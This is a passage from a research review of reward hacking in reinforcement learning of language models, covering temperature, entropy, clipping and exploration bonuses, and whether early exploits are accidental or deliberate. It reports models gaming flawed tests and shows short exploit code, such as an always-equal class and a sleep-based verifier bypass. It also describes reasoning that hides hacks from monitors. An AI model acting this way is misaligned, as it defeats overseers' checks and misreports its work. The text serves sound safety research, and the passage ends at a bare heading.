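A run of 51,200 rollouts would have about a 5% chance of sampling the three-choice exploit at temperature 1, 39% at 1.2, and practically none at 0.6.

The row for 0.7 applies to the largest set of coding runs, all 325 of which Deng and colleagues sampled at that temperature. In a two-way choice at this temperature, their cut-off at the most likely 95% removes an exploit completely unless its probability at temperature 1 is at least about 11%. The exploits in those runs must therefore have come from series of fairly likely choices. Hu and colleagues used temperature 1 without a cut-off, so their models could sample much rarer options. The two studies used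 different models, problems and loopholes, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect of temperature.

### Why a high temperature can break a program

A higher temperature raises the chance of every unlikely token, including the many that make no sense. Suppose a program has 300 tokens, and at each position 1,000 tokens would break it, with a combined probability of 0.0001 at temperature 1. At that temperature, 97% of programs avoid all of these tokens. At 1.2 the share falls to 64%, and at 1.5 only about one program in 600 avoids them.

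The best temperature for finding an exploit depends on the exploit's length. If the three-choice exploit sits in a 300-token program, working versions are about six times more common at temperature 1.2 than at 1, but less common at 1.5 than at 1. If the exploit takes only 20 tokens, as ending the test process early might, it is nearly 60 times more common at 1.5 than at 1. Very high temperatures should therefore favour short exploits over honest solutions, which are usually longer.

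Real models can lose most of their accuracy when the sampling temperature rises from 1 to 1.5. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (Zhou, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO at temperature 1 and tested it at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. On a set of competition-style maths problems, its accuracy was 66.8% at 0.1, 73.8% at 1 and 0.4% at 1.5. The accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model fell less, from 81.2% at temperature 1 to 25.2% at 1.5.

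*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tests temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 in reinforcement learning on coding problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. The lower temperatures kept entropy more stable but produced models that were worse at coding, while high temperatures could make entropy explode. *Thyme* (2025) trains a model to reason about images with the help of code. Faulty code made many of its rollouts unusable, so the sampler switches to temperature 0 whenever the model starts writing code and returns to 1 for the reasoning. With that rule, training can find an exploit only if the reasoning makes it the most likely code to write. Neither paper reports on exploits.

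### Temperatures that change within a response

Some newer methods vary the temperature from token to token. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) starts each response at a high temperature and lowers it as the response gets longer, from 1.2 to 0.1 in one illustration, to explore early and exploit late. Exploration comes first because a response's early tokens have higher entropy, and branching there gave better results than branching later.

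A schedule like this would affect some exploits more than others. A model that plans to hard-code the expected answers may commit to the plan near the beginning, when the temperature is high. In the LeetCode environment, a replacement `run_tests()` usually comes after the solution. If the temperature has fallen to 0.1 by then, a continuation that would have a 10% chance at temperature 1 has a chance of about three in ten billion.

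A model can also learn to set its own temperature. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind the maths tests above) added a small network that reads the model's internal state before each token and either keeps the current temperature or draws a new one from a set range. Training uses the same reward for the temperature choices and the token choices. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the learned temperature gave an average accuracy of 40.9% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 37.6%, 38.5% and 39.6% at fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2. The network set high temperatures at uncertain steps in the reasoning and low ones for calculations and final answers.

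If the reward came from flawed tests, a successful exploit would also reinforce the temperatures that led to it. The network could then learn to explore at the points where exploits begin, although nobody seems to have tested this.

### Entropy and its collapse

At a single position, the policy's entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

and researchers usually report the average over all the tokens in a sample of responses. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, a choice at 90% to 10% has 0.33, and a choice at 99.9% to 0.1% has 0.008.

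Average entropy is a poor measure of whether the policy can still produce a particular exploit. Most positions have very low entropy, and much of the total comes from a minority of "forking tokens", where the response could take a different direction. An exploit that the policy starts once in a thousand responses adds only about 0.007 nats at a single position, which is negligible in an average over hundreds of tokens. Entropy can therefore look collapsed while the exploit is still common enough for a run to find within a few steps.

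*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes entropy collapse as a feedback loop in which reinforcing successes narrows the policy, the narrower policy finds fewer new successes, and training then reinforces an even narrower set. Consistent with this account, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces collapse mainly to tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites a finding that raising the temperature postpones collapse but does not stop entropy from falling.

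Cui and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward and entropy follow a simple curve during training, which *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) summarises. The equation is

R = −a·e^H + b,

where R is the reward and researchers fit the constants a and b to each run. When entropy reaches zero, the reward reaches its ceiling of b − a. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, for example, the reward is 0.54 at an entropy of 0.6, 0.63 at 0.3, and 0.70 at zero. On this account, a policy trades entropy for reward and stops improving when it has no entropy left. The curve describes steady refinement of what the model already does. A run that discovers an exploit for every problem would presumably leave the curve, since its reward could then rise well above the old ceiling.

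A policy also loses entropy as it learns the task. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents over more than 75 turns of tool use, therefore counts a fall in entropy as collapse only if the reward has also stopped rising. Training then returns to a checkpoint from before the collapse and continues with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. This rule would not detect a run that is switching to an exploit, because the reward keeps rising as entropy falls. It would restart exploration in runs that have stalled on honest solutions, where a new exploit would have little competition from better honest solutions.

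### Raising the upper clipping limit

Clipping affects how quickly a rare choice can grow after it has earned a reward. Training often makes several small updates from one batch of rollouts, and GRPO limits the total change to each token. It compares the token's current probability with its probability when the model generated the rollout:

r = π(token) / π_old(token).

For a token with advantage A, the objective is

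min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ).

If the advantage A is positive, raising the probability ratio r above 1 + ε brings no further gain, so the update stops increasing the token's probability. This limits mainly rare choices. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to only about 0.012 in one clipped update, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can't reach because probabilities can't exceed 1.

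Yu and colleagues introduced DAPO, a variant of GRPO, in 2025, partly to deal with this. It separates the two limits and raises the upper one to 0.28, so the token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 in one update. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes at least 22 clipped updates with the original upper limit and at least 16 with the raised one.

None of this helps a run sample its first exploit at the start of training, when the policy is still the starting model. Later, a higher limit could help by slowing the loss of rare options that the run has not yet tried. Its more direct effect is on reinforcement, where it lets a rare solution become common faster once rewarded, whether that solution is an exploit or honest.

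Entropy bonuses and clipping limits don't always affect entropy in the same way. *Magistral* (2025) compared an entropy bonus with a higher upper clipping limit. On maths problems alone, entropy fell despite the bonus, while the higher limit kept it up. On a mixture of maths and code, the same bonus made entropy explode, while the higher limit let it decline gradually. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that entropy rose when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on random rewards without clipping. Its theoretical analysis suggests that whether entropy rises or falls depends on how concentrated the policy is at the start. The same setting could therefore increase or reduce exploration, depending on the model and the data.

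### Exploration bonuses

An exploration bonus changes the reward or the training objective to favour variety. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists many recent versions, most of which reward uncertainty about the next token, responses that differ from earlier ones, or responses that a model predicts poorly.

The simplest exploration bonus is an entropy bonus, which adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a small coefficient, to the objective. The coefficient is hard to set. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), entropy grew uncontrollably partway through training when the coefficient was constant, but not when it adapted during the run. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds a capped entropy term to each token's advantage, so the bonus shrinks as the model becomes more confident.

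A curiosity bonus gives a model extra reward for unusual responses. In one version, random network distillation, a fixed neural network with random weights turns each response into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The second network predicts poorly for unfamiliar kinds of response, so its error serves as the bonus. *CDE* (2025) instead bases the bonus on how unlikely the response was under the model's own probabilities. A model could exploit such a bonus by writing strange text, so *CDE* caps it at a fraction of the ordinary reward.

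Novelty bonuses often go only to responses that pass the verifier. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gives a clear example, developed for puzzles and maths. The algorithm works in four steps:

1. For each rollout, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning computes −log p for every token. The novelty score s is the average of the k largest values, so it reflects the most surprising parts of the response.
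2. Among the rollouts for the same prompt that passed, the algorithm calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these scores.
3. Each passing rollout receives z = (s − μ)/σ, cut off at −2 and 2.
4. The new reward is R + αz for a rollout that passed and R for one that failed.

Suppose that five of 16 rollouts for a coding problem pass. Four are honest solutions with a novelty score of 2, and one replaces the test function and has a score of 6. The five scores have a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 1.6, so z is −0.5 for the honest solutions and 2 for the exploit. If the reward for a pass is 1 + αz and α is 0.1, each honest solution gets 0.95 and the exploit gets 1.2. GRPO's formula then gives them advantages of about 1.4 and 1.9. Without the bonus, all five would have an advantage of about 1.5.

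The calculation does not distinguish a new solution from a new exploit. The bonus favours the exploit because the starting model gave it such a low probability. Later in training, with four exploits and one honest solution among the passes, the exploits would receive 1.05 and the honest solution 0.8, because the frozen starting model still gives the exploit a low probability, however common it has become. If the starting model gave the usual exploit a high probability and the honest solution a low one, the bonus would favour the honest solution.

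*ExTra* (2026) compares each response with a memory of earlier responses to the same prompt, so an exploit's exploration bonus should shrink as the model repeats it. Only responses with a positive reward can receive the bonus, a condition *ExTra* describes as essential. This keeps the model from collecting bonuses for nonsense, but an exploit that passes the tests still qualifies. *ExTra* also generates additional attempts, starting from a given prefix, for prompts that no rollout in the group has solved. A single exploit would receive the strongest reinforcement on these prompts.

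*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) found that adding an exploration bonus, random network distillation, directly to DAPO's reward increased diversity but made the model worse at things it could already do, such as general knowledge tests. The method therefore trains an explorer with the bonus, filters its responses, and fine-tunes a second model on them before training that model with ordinary reinforcement learning. This protects the second model from the explorer's other faults, but an exploit would pass a filter that uses the same tests as the reward, and the second model would learn it.

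### Two opposite predictions

More exploration should uncover exploits sooner, since each unusual attempt is another chance to find one. An example from the video game NetHack supports this. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how Klissarov and colleagues trained agents to play it with an additional reward based on a language model's assessment of progress. The agents learned to take drugs in the game and hallucinate reaching their goal, which counted as success. Earlier algorithms in the same environment had not found this exploit. Klissarov and colleagues speculated that the new reward let the agents explore more deeply and reach rarer parts of the game, but they did not test that explanation.

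More exploration could also protect against exploits by finding honest solutions first. In *Kevin*, which trained models to write GPU kernels, the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rarely wrote a correct kernel, so its hacks were often the only rollouts with a positive reward, and GRPO reinforced them strongly. The researchers switched to a more capable model, QwQ-32B, to get more honest successes. Some hacking remained, such as optimising only the easy operations and leaving the important ones to the existing library. Wider sampling could have a similar effect to switching models if it also raised the honest success rate.

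A rough calculation suggests that, at the beginning of training, greater discovery would usually matter more than the extra honest solutions. Suppose a higher temperature makes an exploit three times more common and raises the number of honest solutions per group of 16 from three to four. The exploit's advantage when it appears falls from about 1.7 to 1.5, but the expected push towards it is still about two and a half times as large. More honest solutions would have to appear on many problems to cancel out the gain in discovery. The balance could change over a whole run, because honest skills also improve with training, so the exploit adds less.

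Entropy collapse has an equally uncertain effect because it can lock in either honest solutions or an exploit, similar to the lock-in that Çağatan and Zhao found in their gridworlds. In Countdown-Code, one model that Khalifa and colleagues had trained to hack did so more often at temperature 0 than at temperature 1, so reducing randomness after an exploit has taken over does not fix the problem.

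In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that low entropy directly speeds up hacking, but their evidence is weak. They fine-tuned three versions of Qwen3-14B on human preferences, varying how closely each should stay to the original model, then trained them further against a learned reward on maths problems. The version kept closest to the original hacked the most, which they attribute to lower entropy. However, the three versions had nearly identical entropies, at about 0.81 to 0.82, and the one that hacked the most gained entropy during the later training. Even if the setting had no effect, three results would fall in the predicted order one time in six.

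### Comparing algorithms under a flawed reward

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three algorithms, GRPO, DAPO and RLOO, on questions about images. The model was supposed to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones, but in this test it earned +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters and used a much larger model to judge how many of the answers were hacks.

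GRPO's hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% across model sizes, while RLOO's was higher, at 67% to 68%. DAPO's rate fell with model size, from 67.2% in the smallest model to 48.5% and then 45.5% in the largest. DAPO has a higher clipping limit than GRPO but had a lower hacking rate in the largest model, so a higher limit did not always come with more hacking. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the limit, because DAPO also differs from GRPO in other ways, including how it selects groups of rollouts for training.

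Yao and colleagues write that exploration can become a liability under a flawed reward because it helps to discover better hacks. They did not vary exploration separately, and the way the algorithms calculate advantages explains their results more directly. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. If one rollout out of 16 contains the phrase, its advantage is 6 with RLOO and about 3.9 with GRPO. If eight contain it, the figures are 3.2 and 1. RLOO therefore pushes harder towards an extreme reward, as Yao and colleagues also point out. This difference affects how fast the phrase spreads after the model has produced it. Until a rollout contains the phrase, every response earns −1, which gives none of the three algorithms a basis for favouring one response over another.

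In the maths experiments at different temperatures, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy during GRPO training stayed near 77% at step 240, while accuracy in a separate evaluation fell from about 74% to 58% within 40 steps. They call this gap reward hacking. Their alternative method, which limits how far the model's probabilities for the training questions drift, roughly halved the average gap.

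The model may have overfitted the training problems or become sensitive to how the software generates text. At the same step, a second evaluation that differed only in how it divided the model between processors gave an accuracy of 66%. The study does not identify an exploit, and a gap of this kind is not evidence of one. Its results are more useful for showing that behaviour at one temperature may not carry over to another. In longer runs of up to 1,000 steps, GRPO's performance broke down after about 400 steps at high temperatures and later at the others. An exploit's starting rate measured at temperature 0.7 may therefore differ from its rate in a run that samples at 1.

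### Evidence from code

Some studies have varied temperature or entropy in code training, but they measured accuracy rather than exploits. The closest to reward hacking is *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), which in one set of runs rewarded a model for its confidence in its own answers instead of for passing tests. A model can earn this reward by being confident in wrong answers. The runs used temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. At 1.2, accuracy on programming problems peaked slightly higher than at the lower temperatures, reaching 15.8% at step 50, but then fell further and finished at 11.0%.

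*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) found a similar pattern when it trained Qwen3-8B with different entropy ceilings. A ceiling of 0.2 slowed learning, while a ceiling of 1.0 sped up early gains but led to a quick decline after the peak. The decline might have involved exploits of the tests or ordinary instability, and the accuracy figures aren't enough to tell which.

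Researchers could test the effect of temperature directly without much difficulty. They could take one starting model, sample 20,000 rollouts at each of several temperatures with no probability cut-off, and count the working exploits. At an exploit rate of 0.09%, they would expect about 18 per temperature, enough to detect a threefold change. They could then train at each temperature, record the first rewarded exploit in each run, and switch the run to a common temperature as soon as that exploit appeared. Differences in onset would then come mostly from discovery rather than from how temperature affects reinforcement. The training update would also have to account for the temperature used to sample each rollout, because otherwise it would treat the samples as if they came from a different policy. Yang corrects for this problem.

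A test of temperature's effect would depend heavily on which exploit it used. In the `run_tests()` environment, a typical run samples the exploit within a few steps, so a higher temperature could bring discovery forward only slightly. A better choice would be an exploit that the model initially samples about once in 100,000 rollouts, which an ordinary run of 51,200 rollouts has only a 40% chance of finding. If a higher temperature tripled the initial sampling rate, that chance would rise to nearly 80%.

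## Are the first exploits accidental or deliberate?

The earliest exploits in a training run often look accidental. In an experiment by EleutherAI, most early exploits came with reasoning that never mentioned cheating, and reasoning that did mention it became usual only when exploits were already fairly common. In a second study, a model used an exploit that it still described as a correct solution. Both findings depend on what models write about their own code, which is an unreliable guide to why they wrote it. The counts of the earliest exploits are also very small.

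### What counts as an accident

An exploit is accidental if ordinary reasoning about the task leads to code that the tests wrongly accept. It is deliberate if the model identifies a flaw in the tests and writes code to use it. EleutherAI's djinn problems include a verifier that automatically passes a test if the program takes more than 100 milliseconds to run. An inefficient but honest program can get full marks by accident, whereas a deliberate exploit might look like this:

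```python
import time

def solve(data):
    time.sleep(0.2)    # slow enough to pass automatically
    return None
```

Researchers have not agreed on a theory of intention for AI systems. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define an agent's intention through the reasons for which it chooses an action, and they argue that researchers can infer intentions from behaviour. For example, researchers could ask whether the model would still have written the delay if slow programs failed. The model would probably have written the inefficient program either way.

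The code alone often doesn't show whether an exploit was deliberate. In one rollout that Deng and colleagues count as a shortcut, the task is to find the fewest copy and paste operations needed to produce n letters. The program returns 0 when n is 1 and returns n otherwise. Returning n is correct for every prime number, so the model may have fitted the examples on purpose, or it may have noticed a pattern and failed to check it. In their environment with visible examples, the researchers count a program as a hack if it passes every example in the prompt and fails every other test, whatever the model was trying to do.

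### Estimating the rate of rare exploits

EleutherAI wanted to detect a growing tendency to exploit tests before exploits became common enough to count. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 14 types of djinn exploit and saved copies of the model during training. It then measured how often each copy used 10 other types on problems that contained hints about the flaw.

To estimate very low rates, EleutherAI used importance sampling. Let y be the opening words of the model's reasoning, and p(y) the probability that the model writes them. The exploit rate is then

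P(exploit) = Σ p(y) · P(exploit | y),

summed over all possible openings. Most samples from p contain no exploit, so the researchers take m openings from another distribution, q, that favours exploits. They let the model continue from each one and compute

(1/m) Σ Eᵢ · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ),

where Eᵢ is 1 if attempt i ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q corrects for choosing openings that the model would rarely write.

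Suppose a model starts by planning an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, and half of these plans succeed. The exploit rate is then one in 20,000, and 100 ordinary samples would almost certainly contain no exploits. If half of the samples from q start with such a plan, 100 of them would contain about 25 exploits. Each exploit has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated exploit rate is 25 × 0.0002/100, which is again one in 20,000.

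The method works best with openings that steer the model towards an exploit but still sound like its own writing. EleutherAI obtained them from a "donor" model:

1. Fine-tune a second copy of GPT-OSS-20B on problems followed immediately by exploits, with no reasoning in between. This copy is the donor.
2. Let the donor reason before it answers. In about 34% of cases it still exploited the verifier, and its reasoning generally revealed the plan.
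3. Give the first few words of that reasoning to the model under test as the start of its own reasoning, and let it continue.
4. Count the exploits and weight each one by p/q.

Fine-tuning did not directly train the donor's reasoning, so its wording should stay close to the original model's, and it did stay closer than the alternatives. At the first checkpoint, the donor's five-word openings had an average log probability of −15.8, compared with −28.8 for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −44.5 for those from a Qwen donor. But −15.8 is still about one chance in seven million, and only 4.1% of attempts that began with the donor's five words ended in an exploit.

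EleutherAI checked the estimates against direct counts, mostly from 64 attempts per problem. It also searched the reasoning behind the exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Estimated exploit rate | Exploits searched | Without exploit words |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 330 million | – | – |
| 6 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 20,000 | 4 | 75% |
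| 15 | 1 in 220 | 1 in 20 million | 56 | 62.5% |
| 44 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 83 | 192 | 16.7% |

At the first checkpoint, the measured exploit rate was about 0.03%, and the estimate was nearly 100,000 times too low. The estimates came close to the measured rates only after exploits became easy to count directly.

### Why the estimates were too low

EleutherAI's explanation is that most early exploits began with harmless reasoning that happened to produce code exploiting the verifier, rather than with a plan to exploit it. The donor's openings contained such a plan from the start, so they didn't cover these more common cases.

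Suppose that, in the invented example, ordinary openings also lead to an exploit three times in 10,000. The true rate is now seven times as high as before, but the 50 or so ordinary openings in the sample will almost certainly lead to none of these accidental exploits, so the estimate stays at one in 20,000. The estimate would still be right on average over a huge number of repetitions, because the rare sample that includes an accidental exploit would give a far higher figure.

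Reasoning about exploits became much more common later in training. If the exploits that EleutherAI searched are typical of their checkpoints, accidental-looking exploits, whose reasoning contained none of the listed words, rose from about 0.28% of attempts at checkpoint 15 to 1.1% at checkpoint 44. Deliberate-looking exploits, whose reasoning contained at least one of the words, rose from about 0.17% to 5.5%. Even in these, the reasoning seldom mentioned exploits at the start. The first exploit word typically appeared about three quarters of the way through the reasoning at checkpoint 15 and about two fifths of the way through at checkpoint 44.

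The more complicated exploits also came later. Four of the ten types did not appear before checkpoint 25. One of them requires the program to search the verifier's running functions for the expected answer, which is hard to do by accident.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. The trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the exploit types that a model would later use in more than 10% of attempts from those that it would not. This fits EleutherAI's explanation, since a growing tendency to plan exploits can predict later hacking even when most current exploits are accidents. But the test covered only 16 cases, and it was easy because eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had not trained on exploits at all.

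### Limits of the word search

The earliest figures are based on very few exploits. At the first checkpoint, EleutherAI saw two in roughly 10,000 attempts, so the true rate could be from about 0.002% to 0.07%. The 75% at checkpoint 6 is three exploits out of four, so the true share could be from about 20% to 99%. The figure for checkpoint 15 is much more precise, but by then the model was exploiting the tests more than ten times as often as at the start.

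The word search can also produce false positives and false negatives. One verifier skips its tests if the code contains the phrase `BYPASS_VERIFICATION_CHECK`, so a model that only quotes the phrase while reading the problem could count as reasoning about an exploit. The search would miss a model that writes "the checker passes in the expected result, so I'll return that", which describes a deliberate exploit without using any of the three words.

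The hints make it even harder to tell accidental exploits from deliberate ones. Some look like explanations of how the verifier works, and if a model adds a bypass phrase because the problem seems to require it, the model is following instructions. Both exploits at the first checkpoint could have happened this way. One used the bypass phrase, and the other accepted the leaked answer as an extra argument.

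EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning would reinforce the reasoning that led to an exploit as well as the code. An accidental exploit would therefore initially strengthen reasoning that did not aim at an exploit, and deliberate reasoning might take longer to appear. The write-up is also inconsistent about the training data, because it describes the tested exploits as new to the model but in one place lists the test problems as the training set.

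### From a supposed solution to an acknowledged exploit

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME) did use reinforcement learning, training Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on competition problems from CodeContests. The model saw only the problem statement, and its reward was the share of tests it passed in an incomplete suite. The testing setup could be exploited in the same three ways that Hu and colleagues studied: with an object that equals anything, an early exit, or a configuration file that hides failures. A rollout counted as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the flawed tests but less than 10% of the complete ones.

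Unlike Hu and colleagues, the PRIME researchers don't mention training their model on documents about the exploits, yet it ended up hacking in about 65% of rollouts. So a model doesn't always need such documents to learn to hack, even if it is Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Partial credit may have helped it learn, since a model could earn some reward before it had a reliable method.

To track what the model understood, the researchers showed each checkpoint the same problems and solutions. They asked whether each solution was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether there was a way it could pass those tests despite being wrong. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0 to 5. Scores for judging correctness crossed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, scores for predicting test results at step 47, and scores for explaining exploits at step 103. Sustained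 hacking began at about step 164.

It would be easy to conclude that the model understood the exploits before it used any, but "sustained hacking" here means a rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations. The first exploits came much earlier. In the researchers' own example, the task is to sort a list, and the model solves it honestly at step 20. By step 40 it is returning something like this:

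```python
class AlwaysEqual:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def solve(nums):
    return AlwaysEqual()
```

Python uses `__eq__` to decide whether two objects are equal, so this object passes the test's comparison with the sorted list. At step 40 the model describes the class as "ensuring equality with the target" and seems to treat the problem as solved. At step 80 it writes, "I'm not sure this truly counts, but I'll go with it." By step 140 it writes that it has not sorted anything and submits the code because the tests will accept it.

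The exploit at step 40 is neither clearly accidental nor clearly deliberate. Such a class can't be the result of a typo, and its only use is to pass a comparison. But the model appears to have treated passing the comparison as the task, without recognising that they were different.

The model's comments on a fixed set of hacks shifted in the same way. At step 40, it explained 82% of them as correct solutions and recognised 11% as wrong. By step 200, those figures were 14% and 74%. The researchers supplied these hacks, so the change in the model's judgement is only indirect evidence of why it wrote its own exploits.

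### How far to trust the judges

The two judging models agreed on 94% of labels, and their average label matched a human's in 92% of the 600 examples people checked. The judges seem to have applied the scoring rules consistently, but the score for judging correctness rewards a clear assessment with specific reasons, and the judges did not see test results. A model could therefore score well by confidently calling a wrong solution correct. This may be why the score rose by step 27 although the model still defended most hacks at step 40.

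The third question also introduces the idea of an exploit, so a model may recognise a flaw when asked that it hadn't thought of while programming. About a third of the exploit explanations the model gave when asked directly were missing from its reasoning in the original rollouts. The model may have known about these exploits without mentioning them, or the question may have given it the idea.

The researchers also looked for patterns in the model's internal activations that corresponded to the three abilities. Removing these patterns reduced hacking by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding tasks fell only from 61% to 59%. This is good evidence that something like these abilities contributes to hacking in a trained model. It is weaker evidence about the first exploits, because the researchers identified the patterns at step 200, using scores from the same two judges.

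### When the reward changes

At about step 180, when the model was hacking in roughly 40% of rollouts, the researchers copied it and continued training the copies with different rewards. For three of the copies, they closed two of the three flaws. Each of these copies moved to the remaining flaw, and after 60 steps it was exploiting that flaw in 49% to 61% of its rollouts.

The model may not have deliberately switched to the remaining exploit, although it looks that way. Nobody told it that anything had changed. Its policy probably already included some use of all three exploits, so training would have reinforced whichever one still earned a reward. However, the model's answers about the remaining exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit rose, so understanding may have helped.

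Another copy received its reward from the complete tests. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model could still answer all three questions well for about 73% of the fixed hacks, almost the same share as before. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, hacking reached a sustained rate of 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run.

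The first exploit in a new run may be deliberate if the starting model previously learned to exploit tests, even if it now behaves honestly. Many released models have already been trained with reinforcement learning on code, so accidental first exploits may be more typical of models without that training.

### Llama, OLMo and smaller models

The main PRIME experiments used a model specialised in code, so its exploits might have depended on unusually heavy training on programs. The researchers repeated the training with general-purpose models from the Llama and OLMo families. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo ended with similar hacking rates, between 45% and 50%, and answered all three questions well for 60% to 65% of the fixed hacks.

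Heavy specialisation in code therefore does not seem necessary. The result does not show that a model could learn these exploits without any code in its pretraining, because general-purpose models are also pretrained on a lot of code. The final rates also do not show whether the three families found their first exploits at the same time or in the same way.

Model size made more difference. The Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked in only 8% of rollouts and answered all three questions well for 10% of those hacks. It may have been unable to understand the flaws, or it may have lacked the programming skill to write a working exploit.

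Models that understood the hacks better did not always hack more. The instruction-tuned Llama model answered well for 82% of the hacks, the most in this comparison, but it hacked in 48% of rollouts, less often than the other instruction-tuned models. In Countdown-Code, Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked, even after fine-tuning on exploits. Its resistance there was probably specific to that task.

### Exploits without stated intent

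Reasoning that doesn't mention an exploit is weak evidence that the exploit was accidental, because reinforcement learning can teach a model an exploit without teaching the model to describe it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on LeetCode problems with ten tests each. A program earned a reward only if it passed at least one test and failed at least one. By the end of training, the models wrote such programs in 59% to 67% of rollouts, compared with 11% to 15% for control models rewarded only for passing every test.

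The models' reasoning rarely showed what they had learned. Across this task and two others, a monitoring model that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. Some models kept reasoning about the stated task, and in some coding runs the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code". When Yan and Hewitt retrained the models with a description of the actual reward in half of the prompts, the models began to state their aim in their reasoning, and the monitor caught 85% of hacks. The coding models hacked about as often as before, so similar behaviour can occur whether or not a model states its intention.

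Training made these exploits several times more common than in the control models, so they are too systematic to be accidents. It is also doubtful that they are deliberate if the model never represents the flaw in any form. Reinforcement can make a behaviour common because it earns a reward, much as selection did with the evolved programs that crashed their opponents.

A better test is to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) gave models maths problems with the correct answer disguised as a problem number. After training, a model often wrote a plausible solution that ended at the leaked answer. When they replaced the leaked number with a wrong one, the model's answers failed, which showed that it had been relying on the leak.

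To find exploits of flawed verifiers, Wang and colleagues rechecked the answers with a corrected verifier. This check cannot distinguish accidental exploits from deliberate ones, because both fail it. Their main detection method cuts the model's reasoning short and measures how early the model can earn the reward. This method treats the starting model's behaviour as honest, so it is poorly suited to detecting exploits that the starting model already produces.

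Repetition is another possible sign of intent. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on text games with planted ways to cheat. Some models played several games before they first cheated, then almost always cheated again. The researchers take this as evidence of intent, along with reasoning in which models acknowledged the rules before breaking them, but they admit that a model may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a planted bug by mistake. Repetition is less informative in reinforcement learning, because the updates would make even an accidental exploit more frequent.

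In the `run_tests()` environment, researchers could adapt the changed-hint test by sampling the starting model with and without the sentence that mentions the function. If the model wrote its own `run_tests()` equally often either way, writing it would be a habit. If it did so only with the sentence, it would be responding in some way to the mention of the evaluation, though it could still have misunderstood the instruction.

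### Accidents that come from the prior

An accidental exploit can still come from the prior, because an exploit is accidental or deliberate depending on the reasoning behind it, not on how often the starting model produces it. In one of Wang and colleagues' coding experiments, the flawed reward accepted any program that contained the word `else`. Human programmers use that word constantly, so a model would earn its first undeserved reward almost immediately, without noticing the flaw or exploring anything unusual. Programs that pass some tests and fail others are also common. Yan and Hewitt's trained control models still wrote them in more than a tenth of rollouts, although they gained nothing by it.

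Other accidents depend little on the prior, such as the evolved program that happened to delete the files used to score it. Deliberate exploits also vary in how much they depend on the prior. If pretraining covered a testing tool well, a model may fairly often generate the idea of ending the process early, but almost never the idea of searching the verifier's memory.

The early exploits in EleutherAI's experiment seem to have come mainly from the prior. The first checkpoint followed a single update on four examples, so its exploit rate of about 0.03% should be close to the model's rate before this training. At that rate, a reinforcement learning run with 256 rollouts per step would have an even chance of sampling such an exploit within about ten steps. The conclusion is tentative because it rests on two exploits and on prompts that contained hints. Still, it suggests that developers should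 measure the starting rate from ordinary samples. If they estimate it from reasoning already directed at cheating, they may miss the exploits most likely to appear first in training.

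## Does training find exploits that the starting model could not produce?

Strictly speaking, training almost never finds exploits that the starting model could not produce, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. A more useful question is whether training finds exploits that would not appear in any practical number of samples from the starting model. Researchers have debated the same question about legitimate skills since 2025. In maths and ordinary programming, training mostly makes the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find. On some unfamiliar puzzles, it has led to solutions that the starting model did not produce in a thousand attempts. These studies count correct answers, so they are only indirect evidence about exploits.

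### Pass@k

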